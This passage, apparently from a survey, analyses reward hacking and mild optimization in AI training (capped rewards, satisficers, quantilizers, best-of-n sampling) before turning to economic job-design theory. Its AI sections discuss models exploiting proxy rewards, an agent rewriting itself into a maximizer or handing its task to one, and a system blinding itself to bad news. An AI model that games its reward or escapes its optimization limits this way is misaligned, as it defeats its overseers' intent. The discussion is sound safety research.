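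Fu and colleagues also tried a curve shifted 3 points to the right, so that an answer had to beat the reference by a wide margin to earn much. At the reference answer's score, the curve's slope was about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. This distant target slowed the model's early learning and did not prevent it from hacking the reward later.

Weakening the incentive to cheat may not be why the sigmoid helped. The main training algorithm in these experiments uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. The sigmoid had less effect with an algorithm that has no critic, which suggests that steadier training accounts for part of the benefit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists bounded rewards, along with KL budgets and early stopping, as ways to keep strong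 optimization from magnifying a proxy's small errors.

Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, because in their runs the model was still good at that point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, warns that the true reward may begin to fall before the proxy levels off. A capped reward calls for more caution, because its curve has to flatten whatever happens to quality.

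### Thresholds and exact targets in practice

A designer may want to maximize one quality and only require enough of another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which does this as a model generates text, without retraining it. At each step, it takes the ten most likely next tokens, estimates the eventual rewards of choosing each one, and favours those with a high primary reward, subject to a KL penalty and a minimum expected value for each secondary reward.

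To justify setting a minimum score for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts and scored them with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. In the main test, the researchers' method, SITAlign, maximized helpfulness while requiring harmlessness to clear a threshold. When GPT-4 judged helpfulness, SITAlign won by a margin of 22.3 percent over a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards.

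The weighted sum did better on harmlessness, so the comparison mainly shows what the designer gains by asking for less harmlessness. The threshold applies to an average, so very safe continuations can offset dangerous ones, and some answers above −12 were harmful. The helpfulness reward remains uncapped, so a model can still exploit a flaw in it. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

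Setting the target too high causes trouble of its own. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a simple learning rule for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The rule values an option at

(its share of past trials) × (its average payoff − S),

where S is the satisfaction level. If an option pays more than S, each use raises its value and the agent settles on it. If every option pays less than S, each use makes the chosen option look worse and the agent moves to another, so it never settles.

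An ambitious target can produce a worse result than a moderate one. Suppose one option pays 0.6 on average and another 0.5. With the target S at 0.55, the agent settles on the better option. With S at 0.45, it may settle on either. With S at 0.8, it divides its choices about 60 to 40 in favor of the better option for as long as it runs, and earns 0.56 on average instead of 0.6.

#### Hitting an exact level

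For exact targets, Heitzig and his collaborators proved that an agent with a correct model of its surroundings can hit any expected total between the lowest and the highest it could achieve. One trivial way is to maximize with some probability and minimize otherwise. If asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, such an agent might randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that make the average temperature right. Their algorithm instead looks for intermediate actions at each step and passes the remaining target on to the next step.

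Passing the target on to later steps takes more than subtracting the reward the agent has already received. Suppose the target is an average total of 10, and the first step gives a reward of 15 or 1 with equal probability. If the agent gets 1, it can collect 9 more and stop at 10. If it gets 15, it cannot give anything back. Its average total across the two cases is therefore 12.5. To bring the average down to 10, it would have to aim for a total of only 5 whenever the first reward is 1.

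In 2023, an intern working with Heitzig built agents of this kind using Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The results were promising in bandit problems but fell short in more complex settings such as small grid worlds. A maximizer only has to identify the best action, but an agent with an exact target needs accurate values. The estimates were too low for much of the training, so some agents began every episode by maximizing, as if the target were out of reach, and overshot it. In the bandit task, they later learned to avoid this.

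### Would a satisficer maximize anyway?

Armstrong doubts that satisficing makes a powerful agent safe. If an agent can rewrite itself, the simplest way to reach its target may be to become a maximizer, since a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. A satisficer has no reason to avoid this change, because reaching the target is all its goal requires.

His readers supplied an example. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. In a coin-toss game, she gets eight if she loses, and if she wins she can either take nine or turn them down and get ten. If she is still a satisficer when she wins, she will take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5 and misses her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and so expect exactly nine. To meet her target, Sally therefore has to turn herself into a maximizer before the toss.

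One reply is that Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine. She would not need to rewrite herself, although in this game she would still act as a maximizer does. In games where several strategies reach the target, she could still choose among them by her original rule.

Another reply is to cap the reward itself, so that Sally would value nine and ten paperclips equally and have no reason to change. She would also lose by handing control to an agent that gambles on enormous prizes. A two-sided target discourages such a handover more strongly, because an agent that wants between 8 and 11 paperclips would do badly to create one that wants as many as possible. Armstrong answers that these agents are already maximizers, with a utility function that stops rising or starts to fall.

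That is correct, and capping a system's goal may not limit how far it goes to meet it. The reference article *Mild optimization* describes an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system gains nothing from a second pink car, but it still prefers a 0.9999 probability that the first one is pink to a 0.999 probability, and it might go to extraordinary lengths to get that small increase. The contractor with a capped bonus and an uncertain finishing date had the same problem.

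The designer can instead accept any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of success. The system may then paint the car and stop, but it may also choose a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 or build another machine that maximizes, since both meet the threshold. *Mild optimization* calls such a system reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it approves of its own way of deciding but also of others. Armstrong told one reader that requiring the system to stay above the threshold forever doesn't solve this, because it could then blind itself so that no bad news would ever lower its estimate.

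The part of the objection about rewriting applies to an agent that can redesign itself or build other agents, and can see how doing so would serve its goal. A capped reward during training gives a language model no such choice, and Fu and colleagues' results do not depend on whether this part of the objection is right. But *Mild optimization* also points out that taking the top-ranked option is often as easy as taking a random good one. A program that writes 100 answers, finds twelve above the threshold and returns the best of them has maximized, even if its designer called it a satisficer. The designer can prevent this by having the program stop at the first acceptable answer, or choose among the twelve by some other criterion. Heitzig's project takes the second approach, and would use the freedom an exact target leaves to favour plans that, for example, change less of the world.

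### Setting the level

The harmlessness test for SITAlign suggests a way to choose a cap. The developer sorts a sample of answers by score, has reviewers grade some from each score range, and sets the cap where the grades stop rising. She should include answers from a model that has already trained on the reward for a while, since the starting model may rarely produce the exploits she wants to catch. If the grades keep rising to the top of the scale, a cap will prevent real improvement.

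She should then keep the cap fixed in terms of the original score and check that the model reaches it on some prompts early in training. This check is essential with a pass/fail reward. If the model never passes, she can lower the threshold or give partial credit below it.

Capping the reward does not limit how far a model's behaviour can drift among answers that receive the same reward. A KL penalty limits some of this drift, but it is still worth having reviewers grade the answers that reach the cap separately, because those answers all receive the same reward whatever their quality.

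## Quantilizers, and how they compare with salaries

A satisficer may choose any policy that meets its target, including the most extreme one. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to avoid this by picking at random among good options. She was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and published the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a system that maximizes its stock market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer with the same goal would pick from the more profitable actions that human traders tend to take.

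### Definition and algorithm

A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions, a proxy that ranks them, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. If p(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes a with probability

- p(a)/q if a ranks above the cutoff for the top fraction q;
- 0 if a ranks below the cutoff.

Actions exactly at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to p(a). *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also uses this rule for ties. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

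A designer can build an approximate quantilizer from any system that she can sample from.

1. Draw N actions independently from the base distribution.
2. Rank them by the proxy, breaking ties at random.
3. Keep the top k, where k is qN rounded up.
4. Return one of those k at random.

With N = 1,000 and q = 0.01, the algorithm returns one of the ten best actions.

### The bound on cost

Let c(a) be any cost that the proxy leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Since the quantilizer never takes an action with a probability above p(a)/q, its expected cost is at most

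Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The designer does not need to know what the cost is. For example, let c be 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else. If the base distribution leads to disaster once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand times. It reaches that rate only if every disaster ranks in the top 1 percent. If disasters have nothing to do with the proxy, the rate stays at one in a million.

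The sampling algorithm obeys the bound exactly, even when N is small. Each of its N draws is action a with probability p(a), and the algorithm returns any given draw with probability at most 1/k. It therefore returns a with probability at most Np(a)/k, which is no more than p(a)/q.

A quantilizer also gets the highest average proxy score of any policy that satisfies the bound for every possible cost. A policy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as under p would violate the bound if all the cost fell on that action. A policy within this limit scores highest by giving the top-ranked actions p(a)/q each until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

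In Gans's three-answer example, the proxy ranks answer 3 first, although it is the worst, and answer 1 second. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer samples from the top half of the base distribution, which contains all of answer 3's 0.02 probability and 0.48 of answer 1's 0.49. It therefore gives answer 3 in 4 percent of cases and answer 1 in the other 96 percent, for an average quality of 0.88. Average quality falls to 0.80 at q = 0.1 and to 0.40 at q = 0.02, where the quantilizer always gives answer 3. Below about q = 0.064, the developer would do better to use the starting model.

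A rare exploit is much less of a threat to a quantilizer than to a model with a KL penalty. Making answer 3 a thousand times rarer lowers the value of q at which quantilizing starts to do harm from 0.064 to about 0.00007, almost in proportion. With the KL penalty, it lowers the corresponding β only from 0.0083 to 0.0022.

### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is the same algorithm with N = n and k = 1. It therefore multiplies any answer's probability by at most n, and has the quantilizer's bound with n in place of 1/q. But best-of-n sampling approaches that limit only for the very top answers, while a quantilizer raises the probability of every answer above the cutoff by the same factor. The table shows average quality in the three-answer example when both methods have the same limit.

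| Largest factor by which any answer can become more likely (1/q or n) | Quantilizer | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.808 |
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.582 |

The quantilizer does better at small factors because it never gives answer 2, which best-of-2 gives about a quarter of the time. It does worse at large factors because it gives answer 3 more often.

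Limiting the factor by which any answer can become more likely also limits KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that factor. For a quantilizer, the divergence is therefore at most ln(1/q), or 4.6 for q = 0.01. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. The reverse does not hold, because a KL divergence of 0.1 still allows one-in-a-million answers to become about 7,000 times more likely. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a q of about 0.9 and makes no answer more than about 1.1 times as likely.

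*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows exactly how quantilizers relate to the KL penalty. If the penalty is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action becomes more likely, instead of KL divergence, the agent's best policy is a quantilizer. That penalty is the limit, as their order goes to infinity, of the Rényi divergences that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Capping the reward gives a KL penalty a similar guarantee. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the penalized optimum makes no answer more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before. For rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 allows a factor of about 22,000, and limiting the factor to 100 requires a β of at least 0.22. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that the best reward within such limits gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it, which makes the model behave like a softened quantilizer.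 Their proof treats the score as the user's true utility, so the threshold does not screen out answers like answer 3.

### Recent work on limiting best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling suffers from what auction theorists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize, and the answer with the highest reward-model score is often one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for choosing how many samples to draw. It uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the n beyond which more samples would lower the average true score. The developer needs the true scores only once, so she can get them from a slow but careful judge.

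They tested this idea on 60,000 answers that a small language model gave to one summarization prompt. The proxy equalled the true score except at the top of the range, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a softer version that picks among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores. When the mismatch affected only the top 5 percent of answers, the softer version got about 10 percent more true reward from about 50 samples onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, sometimes with 25 percent label noise. Quality again rose and then fell in some runs, and a well-chosen n or softness avoided the fall. In runs where the proxy's scores consistently conflicted with the larger model's, the unmodified starting model did best.

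Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the search easy. They state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it does not hold that broadly. Suppose the only good answers are those the proxy ranks between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 21 percent of the time at n = 1, 7 percent at n = 5 and 70 percent at n = 250, before the rate falls towards zero. A developer should therefore test widely spaced values of n and not stop at the first decline.

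Ordinary best-of-n also ties the risk of reward hacking to the number of samples. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate them by returning a random answer from the top 1/M of the samples. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they derive it as a regularized form of best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, meaning how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the starting model. Up to constant factors, the loss relative to some better policy is at most the sum of

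- Mε, where ε measures how often the proxy and the judge disagree about two of the starting model's answers;
- the share of the better policy's output that would require making answers more than M times as likely;
- 1/N, where N is the number of samples.

Drawing more samples now only helps. The developer still has to tune M, because a larger M lets in more errors and a smaller one rules out more good answers. Sriraman and Block prove that no method of choosing among samples can do much better in the worst case, and that ordinary best-of-n does about as well if n is chosen well, so they expect best-of-n to stay more popular.

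A win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a catastrophic one as the same loss. Huang and colleagues (2025), whose earlier analysis Sriraman and Block discuss, used average true reward instead and found best-of-n suboptimal. When a few answers could do enormous harm, the bound on expected cost is more relevant than either result about win rates.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The bound is useful only if the base distribution rarely produces harm. If one in twenty of the starting model's answers is harmful, every answer from a quantilizer with a q of 0.05 could be harmful. Rare disasters are also hard to check for. To be 95 percent confident that the base rate is no higher than one in a million, a developer would need about three million samples with no disasters.

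*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to describe how a good and capable person would do a task, and using its answers as the base distribution. The model may instead portray someone who only believes they are good. Stricter filtering, or asking for exceptional ability, also makes it more likely that the model is imitating something unlike the people it learned from, such as a deceptive AI posing as an expert. One reader of the essay replied that the statistical factor of 1/q matters less than whether the base distribution is safe to begin with.

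The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer succeeds. If the base distribution solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it at most once in ten thousand. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. If its base distribution imitates human solvers poorly, it will rarely produce a solution, and a quantilizer will probably fail at a task the system could otherwise do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful.

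This overstates the problem, because 1/q is only an upper limit on the factor by which the rates of success and harm can rise. The proxy should rank successes near the top, so their rate may rise by nearly the full factor, while harm rises that much only if the proxy also favours harmful actions. Another reply to the essay points out that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than its own base distribution.

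#### Repeated decisions

The bound applies to one decision. Over a million decisions, a base distribution with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per decision causes one disaster on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer may cause a hundred.

The increase can be far larger when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes twenty yes-or-no choices, each with even odds under the base distribution, and one particular combination completes a fraud. The base distribution produces that combination about once in a million tries. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with q = 0.5 could produce it every time, because each choice can double the probability, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

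The designer can instead quantilize over complete plans, which limits the overall factor to 2. She then has to generate and rank whole plans, which gets harder as the plans get longer and outcomes depend more on other people. For a language model, this means ranking finished answers instead of quantilizing each token. Quantilizing each decision separately is safe only if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, in which case the factor stays at 1/q.

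#### Hidden benefits and the cost of sampling

Another weakness MIRI lists is that ordinary actions may have very good or very bad effects that the proxy does not capture. Suppose half of the base actions do 10 units of hidden good and the other half do 10 units of hidden harm, so the base distribution has no net effect on average. If the proxy happens to give higher scores to the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 10 units of harm on average. This satisfies the bound, which allows twice the base distribution's average harm of 5, but the quantilizer no longer takes the good actions that offset the harm.

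Quantilizers also use a lot of compute on sampling. With a q of 0.01, each decision takes at least 100 samples and gets only about 6.6 bits of selection (log₂ 100). *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that developers would gain more by using that compute for a larger model or longer training. One proposed reply is to train a second model on the selected answers, so that the developer has to do the sampling only once. But the second model isn't guaranteed to keep the limit of 1/q, because it might generalize from those answers in ways that the base distribution never would.

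#### Delegating to a maximizer

A satisficer may hand its task to a maximizer, as Armstrong argued. The probability that a quantilizer does so is at most 1/q times the probability under its base distribution, so MIRI expects it to avoid such delegation if the base distribution makes it very unlikely. Delegation is plausibly that rare in a base distribution of household chores. But engineers and investors use optimization software every day, and a quantilizer that imitates them may well do the same.

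### Choosing q

If the base rate of disasters is p and the designer will accept a rate of at most d, she needs a q of at least p/d. For example, a base rate of one in a million and a tolerance of one in a hundred thousand require a q of at least 0.1. This formula protects against the worst case, but it does not show which q gives the best results. As with β, the best q depends on how good the top-ranked answers really are. In the three-answer example, quantilizing would be harmful at any q below about 0.21 if answer 3 had a quality of −1, while the best q would be 0.02 or less if its quality were 0.95.

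*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more generally that developers cannot locate in advance the point where optimizing a proxy turns harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. The argument does not give a value for that limit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open the question of when an agent could adapt its own threshold as it learns. In practice, a developer has to choose q by experiment, as she would choose β, and then use the larger of that q and p/d.

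The designer might also discard the top of the ranking, where exploits are often found. In the three-answer example, removing the top 2 percent and sampling from the next 49 percent always gives answer 1, with a quality of 0.9. A reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) accepts this approach for simple one-off tasks such as stacking blocks. But another reply warns that the best place to cut can depend heavily on small errors in the designer's knowledge of the proxy's mistakes. If answer 3 were the best answer, the same cut would remove it.

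### Salaries, caps, penalties and quantilizers compared

| Arrangement | What decides behaviour where the reward makes no difference | What happens at the top of the scale | What is guaranteed, and when | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | The agent's habits and norms, and the principal's instructions | High scores earn nothing | Pay does not distort the work; the work is useful if the agent is willing to do it without a bonus | How the agent works when nobody rewards the measure |
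| Salary with a quota | The same, once the agent is safely past the quota | Scores above the quota earn nothing extra | The agent meets the quota, if he can and wants to keep his job | What level is good enough and within reach |
| Capped bonus | The same, once the agent is safely past the cap | Scores above the cap earn nothing extra | Exploits above the cap bring no gain, if the agent can tell when he has reached it | Where higher scores stop meaning better work |
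| KL penalty | The reference policy | The highest-scoring answers gain the most | Average drift stays limited at a given β; a bounded reward also limits each answer's gain | The quality of the reference policy, the scale of the reward and a suitable β |
| Satisficing | Whatever rule picks among acceptable policies | The highest-scoring policy is as acceptable as any other | The average score meets the target, if the target is attainable; harm has no limit | An attainable target and a safe rule for choosing |
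| Quantilizing | The base distribution | Each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely | Expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, for one decision and any non-negative cost | That the base distribution is safe, and a suitable q |

A flat wage works like a quantilizer with q = 1, because in both cases the measure has no effect and existing behaviour continues. A KL penalty and a quantilizer both reweight a fixed distribution, but the KL penalty limits the average departure from it, while the quantilizer limits every departure. A salary with a quota works like satisficing, since any result above a fixed level is acceptable.

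A capped bonus and a quantilizer both ignore differences among high scores, but a salesperson can reach the cap by a method that nobody has used before, while a quantilizer cannot use such a method. The quantilizer's cutoff is also relative to the base distribution, so it is higher on easy tasks and lower on hard ones, whereas a cap or quota stays where the designer set it.

A salary resembles a quantilizer with a small q only loosely. A salaried worker doesn't chase the measure because he gains nothing by it, so a one-dollar bonus may be enough to make him start. A quantilizer holds back because it draws its actions at random, so lowering q from 1 to 0.99 changes at most 1 percent of its choices. A salary also leaves room for the worker's judgement in situations nobody anticipated. A salaried mover who sees a vase in her path can walk around it, while a quantilizer that imitates movers may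 break vases up to 1/q times as often as they do.

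## Grouping tasks into separate jobs

Weakening a reward protects the unmeasured tasks but reduces effort on the measured one. A principal who can hire two agents may be able to avoid this tradeoff by giving the measured task to one and the unmeasured tasks to the other. A school, for example, could pay one teacher a bonus for drilling basic skills and pay another a flat wage to teach writing.

In the earlier example, a worker likes to put in two units of effort and produces 4√t from t units on either of two tasks, only one of which has a measure. Suppose the principal hires two such workers, and output on each task depends on their combined effort. If both earn flat wages and divide their time evenly, they produce 11.3 in total. If one instead does only the unmeasured task on a flat wage, he produces 5.7. The principal can then pay the other a bonus on the measured task, where he produces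 up to 6.4 after subtracting his effort cost, for a total of 12.1.

### Sorting tasks by how well they can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove three results about grouping tasks in a different setting, where every task has a measure but luck affects some measures more than others. The principal has already decided how much effort each task needs, and she wants to get that effort as cheaply as possible from two identical agents who dislike risk.

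Suppose there are six tasks, each needing one unit of effort. Four are easy to measure, with an error variance of 1 each, and two are hard to measure, with an error variance of 9 each. An agent whose tasks require t units of effort in total bears an effort cost of t²/2, so his marginal cost of effort on any task is t. The incentive strength on each of his tasks must therefore equal t. The principal must also compensate him for risk, which costs rt²/2 times the total error variance of his tasks, where r is his risk aversion.

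If one agent takes the two hard tasks and the other the four easy ones, their rates are 2 and 4. Their effort costs are 2 and 8, and their total risk cost is (r/2)(4 × 18 + 16 × 4) = 68r. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Cost if r = 0.01 | Cost if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents share every task equally | 9 + 198r | 11.0 | 28.8 |
| Three tasks each, with both hard tasks in one job | 9 + 99r | 10.0 | 18.9 |
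| Two hard tasks in one job, four easy tasks in the other | 10 + 68r | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Two easy tasks in one job, the other four in the other | 10 + 164r | 11.6 | 26.4 |

According to Proposition 5, the two agents should never share responsibility for a task. When they share all six, both have to earn the full rate on every task, so the principal has to compensate both agents for the risk in each measure. She can always do better by dividing the shared tasks between them while keeping each agent's total load the same, because each agent then bears the risk of fewer tasks.

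Proposition 6 concerns agents with unequal loads. The busier agent needs a higher rate on everything he does, and a high rate on a noisy measure is expensive. The hard-to-measure tasks therefore belong in the lighter job, so putting them there costs 96r less than putting two easy-to-measure tasks there. When tasks also differ in other ways, Holmstrom and Milgrom rank them by error variance divided by the product of the time the task takes and the square of the measure's response to effort.

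Under Proposition 7, the loads should also be unequal if the tasks differ in this ranking, even though the agents are identical. The agent with the hard tasks should have less work and weaker incentives. In the example, sorting beats an equal split only if r exceeds 1/31, or about 0.03, but this threshold exists only because the tasks come in whole units. If the agent with both hard tasks could pass a small piece e of his easy task to the other agent, the effort cost would rise by e² and the risk cost would fall by about 48r·e. A small enough transfer would therefore always lower the total cost.

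These proofs depend on risk aversion. If r is zero, the principal should equalize the loads, and it doesn't matter who does what. A more intuitive reason for sorting is that a strong reward for the easily measured tasks then pulls no effort away from the hard-to-measure ones. This reason can hold without risk aversion, as the example of the two workers shows, but it requires someone who will do the unmeasured work on a flat wage.

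### When sorting fails

Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates the principal's freedom to group tasks. She cannot assign the speed of a piece of work to one person and its quality to another, because a worker on piece rates can always sew a shirt faster by taking less care, whoever is officially responsible for quality.

Correlated errors can also reverse the result. Suppose the same luck affects both hard tasks, as when two sales territories depend on one industry. The agent who holds both bears much more risk, and sorting costs 10 + 104r. Giving each agent one hard task and two easy ones still costs 9 + 99r, which is less at any r. The principal may save even more by comparing the two agents' results, since a bad year for both suggests bad luck. If the errors tend to cancel out, she has a reason to put the tasks in the same job.

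Uneven task sizes can have the same effect. If each hard task takes two units of effort and each easy task takes half a unit, sorting puts the noisiest measures in the heavier job and costs 10 + 152r. An even mix again costs 9 + 99r.

### Tasks that work against each other

Besides measurability, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) consider conflicts between tasks and the clarity of an agent's mission as bases for grouping tasks. A clear mission matters for people who work to build a reputation, because outsiders learn little about someone's ability from results that mix many kinds of work. In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) draws from the work on conflicts the rule that conflicting tasks should not be put in one job.

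The theory of conflicting tasks comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which considers an agent who must look for evidence both for and against a decision when the principal can reward only the outcome. Suppose a search on either side finds evidence half the time. If the agent finds evidence on one side only, that side wins, and if he finds both or neither, nothing changes. If he earns a bonus when either side wins, he will earn it half the time whether he searches one side or both, because the second piece of evidence often cancels the first. He therefore has no reason to search both sides.

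Two advocates who each get a bonus for winning have a reason to search for evidence. If both search, each wins a quarter of the time, while an advocate who stops searching never wins. But each also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the principal needs to hear both. Balmaceda notes in later work that opposing agents may also sabotage each other or collude.

An experiment in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) supports the basic prediction. In it, 474 subjects played a game in which salespeople could promote one or two products. When success with one product made the other harder to sell, subjects chose high effort on both significantly less often if one salesperson handled both than if each product had its own salesperson. Without the conflict, the principal did better with a single salesperson. This is direct evidence about how people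 respond to splitting a job, although the tasks were artificial and the subjects chose effort levels in a laboratory.

The rule can fail when one task follows another. Schmitz (2012), in *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered*, studies a project with two stages, such as designing a tunnel and then building it, where an ambitious design may be harder to build within budget. The principal cannot fine the agents for failure, so she must motivate them with bonuses that more than compensate them for their effort.

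Suppose a project has a design stage and a building stage. Effort costs 1 in each, and each succeeds 20 percent of the time without it. Effort raises the design's chance of success by 40 percentage points. It raises the building stage's chance by 50 points if the design failed but only 30 if it succeeded. Hiring one contractor for both stages costs the principal 2.90 on average, while hiring two costs 3.06. After a successful design, the builder needs a larger bonus because effort raises the chance of success by less, and a contractor who does both stages works harder on the design to get that bonus. If effort in the building stage instead adds 50 points after a successful design and 30 after a failed one, two contractors cost 3.01 and one costs 3.17.

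### When one job does better

A single job has another advantage when the principal can reward the success of the whole project. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014) analyses workers who are indifferent to risk and cannot be fined. Suppose a project succeeds 20 percent of the time without effort, 50 percent with effort on one of two tasks, and 80 percent with effort on both. Effort on each task costs the worker 1. One worker will do both tasks for a bonus of 3.33 on success, which costs the principal 2.67 on average. Two workers would each need that bonus, so the principal would pay 5.33 on average.

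Balmaceda finds that a single job is better than separate jobs unless the tasks reinforce each other and success is worth too little to justify effort on all of them. In that case, a bonus large enough to get a single worker to do one task makes him do the others as well, whereas with separate workers the principal can choose to pay for only some of the tasks. This result applies to a measure that covers every task, so it doesn't support combining a measured task with one that the measure misses.

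Splitting the work can be better even when the measure is shared, as Corts (2007) shows in *Teams versus individual accountability*. Two people sell industrial equipment to two customers, and both selling and customer care affect sales. The firm sees only the total sales to each customer. Suppose a unit of care raises sales twice as much as a unit of selling, but both are worth the same to the firm. If each person handles one customer, a single bonus rate has to cover both kinds of work, and each puts twice as much effort into care as into selling. Without risk, the best rate achieves 90 percent of the possible surplus.

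If one person instead sells to both customers and the other looks after both, the firm can pay them different rates on the same two sales figures. A rate of 1 for the seller and 0.5 for the person in charge of care achieves the full surplus. Corts calls this a team because both people's pay depends on their joint results. It exposes each person to luck in both sales figures, so in this example it does better only when r times the variance of each figure is below about 0.3.

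Corts's model contradicts Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice when a firm can measure sales to one customer precisely and sales to the other hardly at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom would give all the well-measured work to one agent, while Corts would divide it between two agents. In his model nobody works without a bonus, so the firm gains nothing by reserving one person for the unmeasured work. The agent with the well-measured customer would still favour care over selling, because one figure covers both. A firm therefore has to find out whether its agents work willingly on a flat wage, and whether each measured task has its own measure.

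Corts shows that when agents do not mind risk, no agent should have more tasks than there are measures, and the principal must be able to use the measures to tell each agent's tasks apart. With six tasks and two measures, the principal needs at least three agents.

Firms seem to match pay to job design. Corts cites Dunlop and Weil's study of American clothing manufacturers, in which 98 percent of firms with traditional assembly lines paid individual piece rates and none paid group incentives. Among firms organized in teams, 80 percent used group incentives and 30 percent used individual piece rates. These figures don't show which arrangements produce better clothes.

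### Separating auditing from consulting

Auditing and consulting are a well-known example of tasks separated by law. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Consulting fees are easy to count, while the care taken in an audit is hard to judge until something goes wrong. An auditor who challenges a client's accounts may also lose the consulting work.

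After Enron collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It bars a public company's auditor from also selling the company bookkeeping, financial systems design, internal auditing and several other services. The auditor may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves.

Evidence that combining these services lowered audit quality is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported in 2002 that companies which bought more other services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their earnings. But Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found in 2004 that fees for systems design and internal auditing had no consistent link to whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They also found that companies that paid their auditors more for tax services corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work.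 Both studies used data from before the ban and found correlations among companies that had chosen what to buy, so neither measures the ban's effect. The law also left one conflict in place, since companies still pay for their own audits.

### Before splitting a job

Before splitting a job, the principal should check whether the agent with the strong bonus can still damage the work he would give up. A factory can move machine maintenance to a separate crew, but an operator on piece rates may still run the machines too hard. The principal could try the split on a few machines and count the breakdowns per thousand items. If breakdowns rise, the operator is still responsible for part of the machines' care, even if his contract leaves it out.

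The principal also has to decide who is responsible for the finished product. After the tasks are split, each agent can do his own task well while the parts fail to fit together. A bonus for the finished product gives both agents a reason to cooperate, but it makes their pay depend on the same luck, and if the measure of the finished product is incomplete, it brings back the original distortion. Making the parts fit is itself a task and is usually hard to measure, so it should go to an agent on a flat wage, who needs the authority to send work back.

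Combining tasks also has costs that a firm may overlook. *Overwhelmed by Routine Tasks* (Demougin and Helm, 2022) models jobs that combine a routine task the firm can verify with skilled work it cannot verify. In the model, more employees do both than would be efficient, and they put too much effort into the routine task.

The main drawback of separating tasks is that workers must hand off unfinished work to one another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that a firm divides into jobs. Adding steps to a job means paying for a worker with more skills, while dividing the steps among more jobs adds hand-offs. The best arrangement therefore depends on the order of the steps as well as on how measurable they are.

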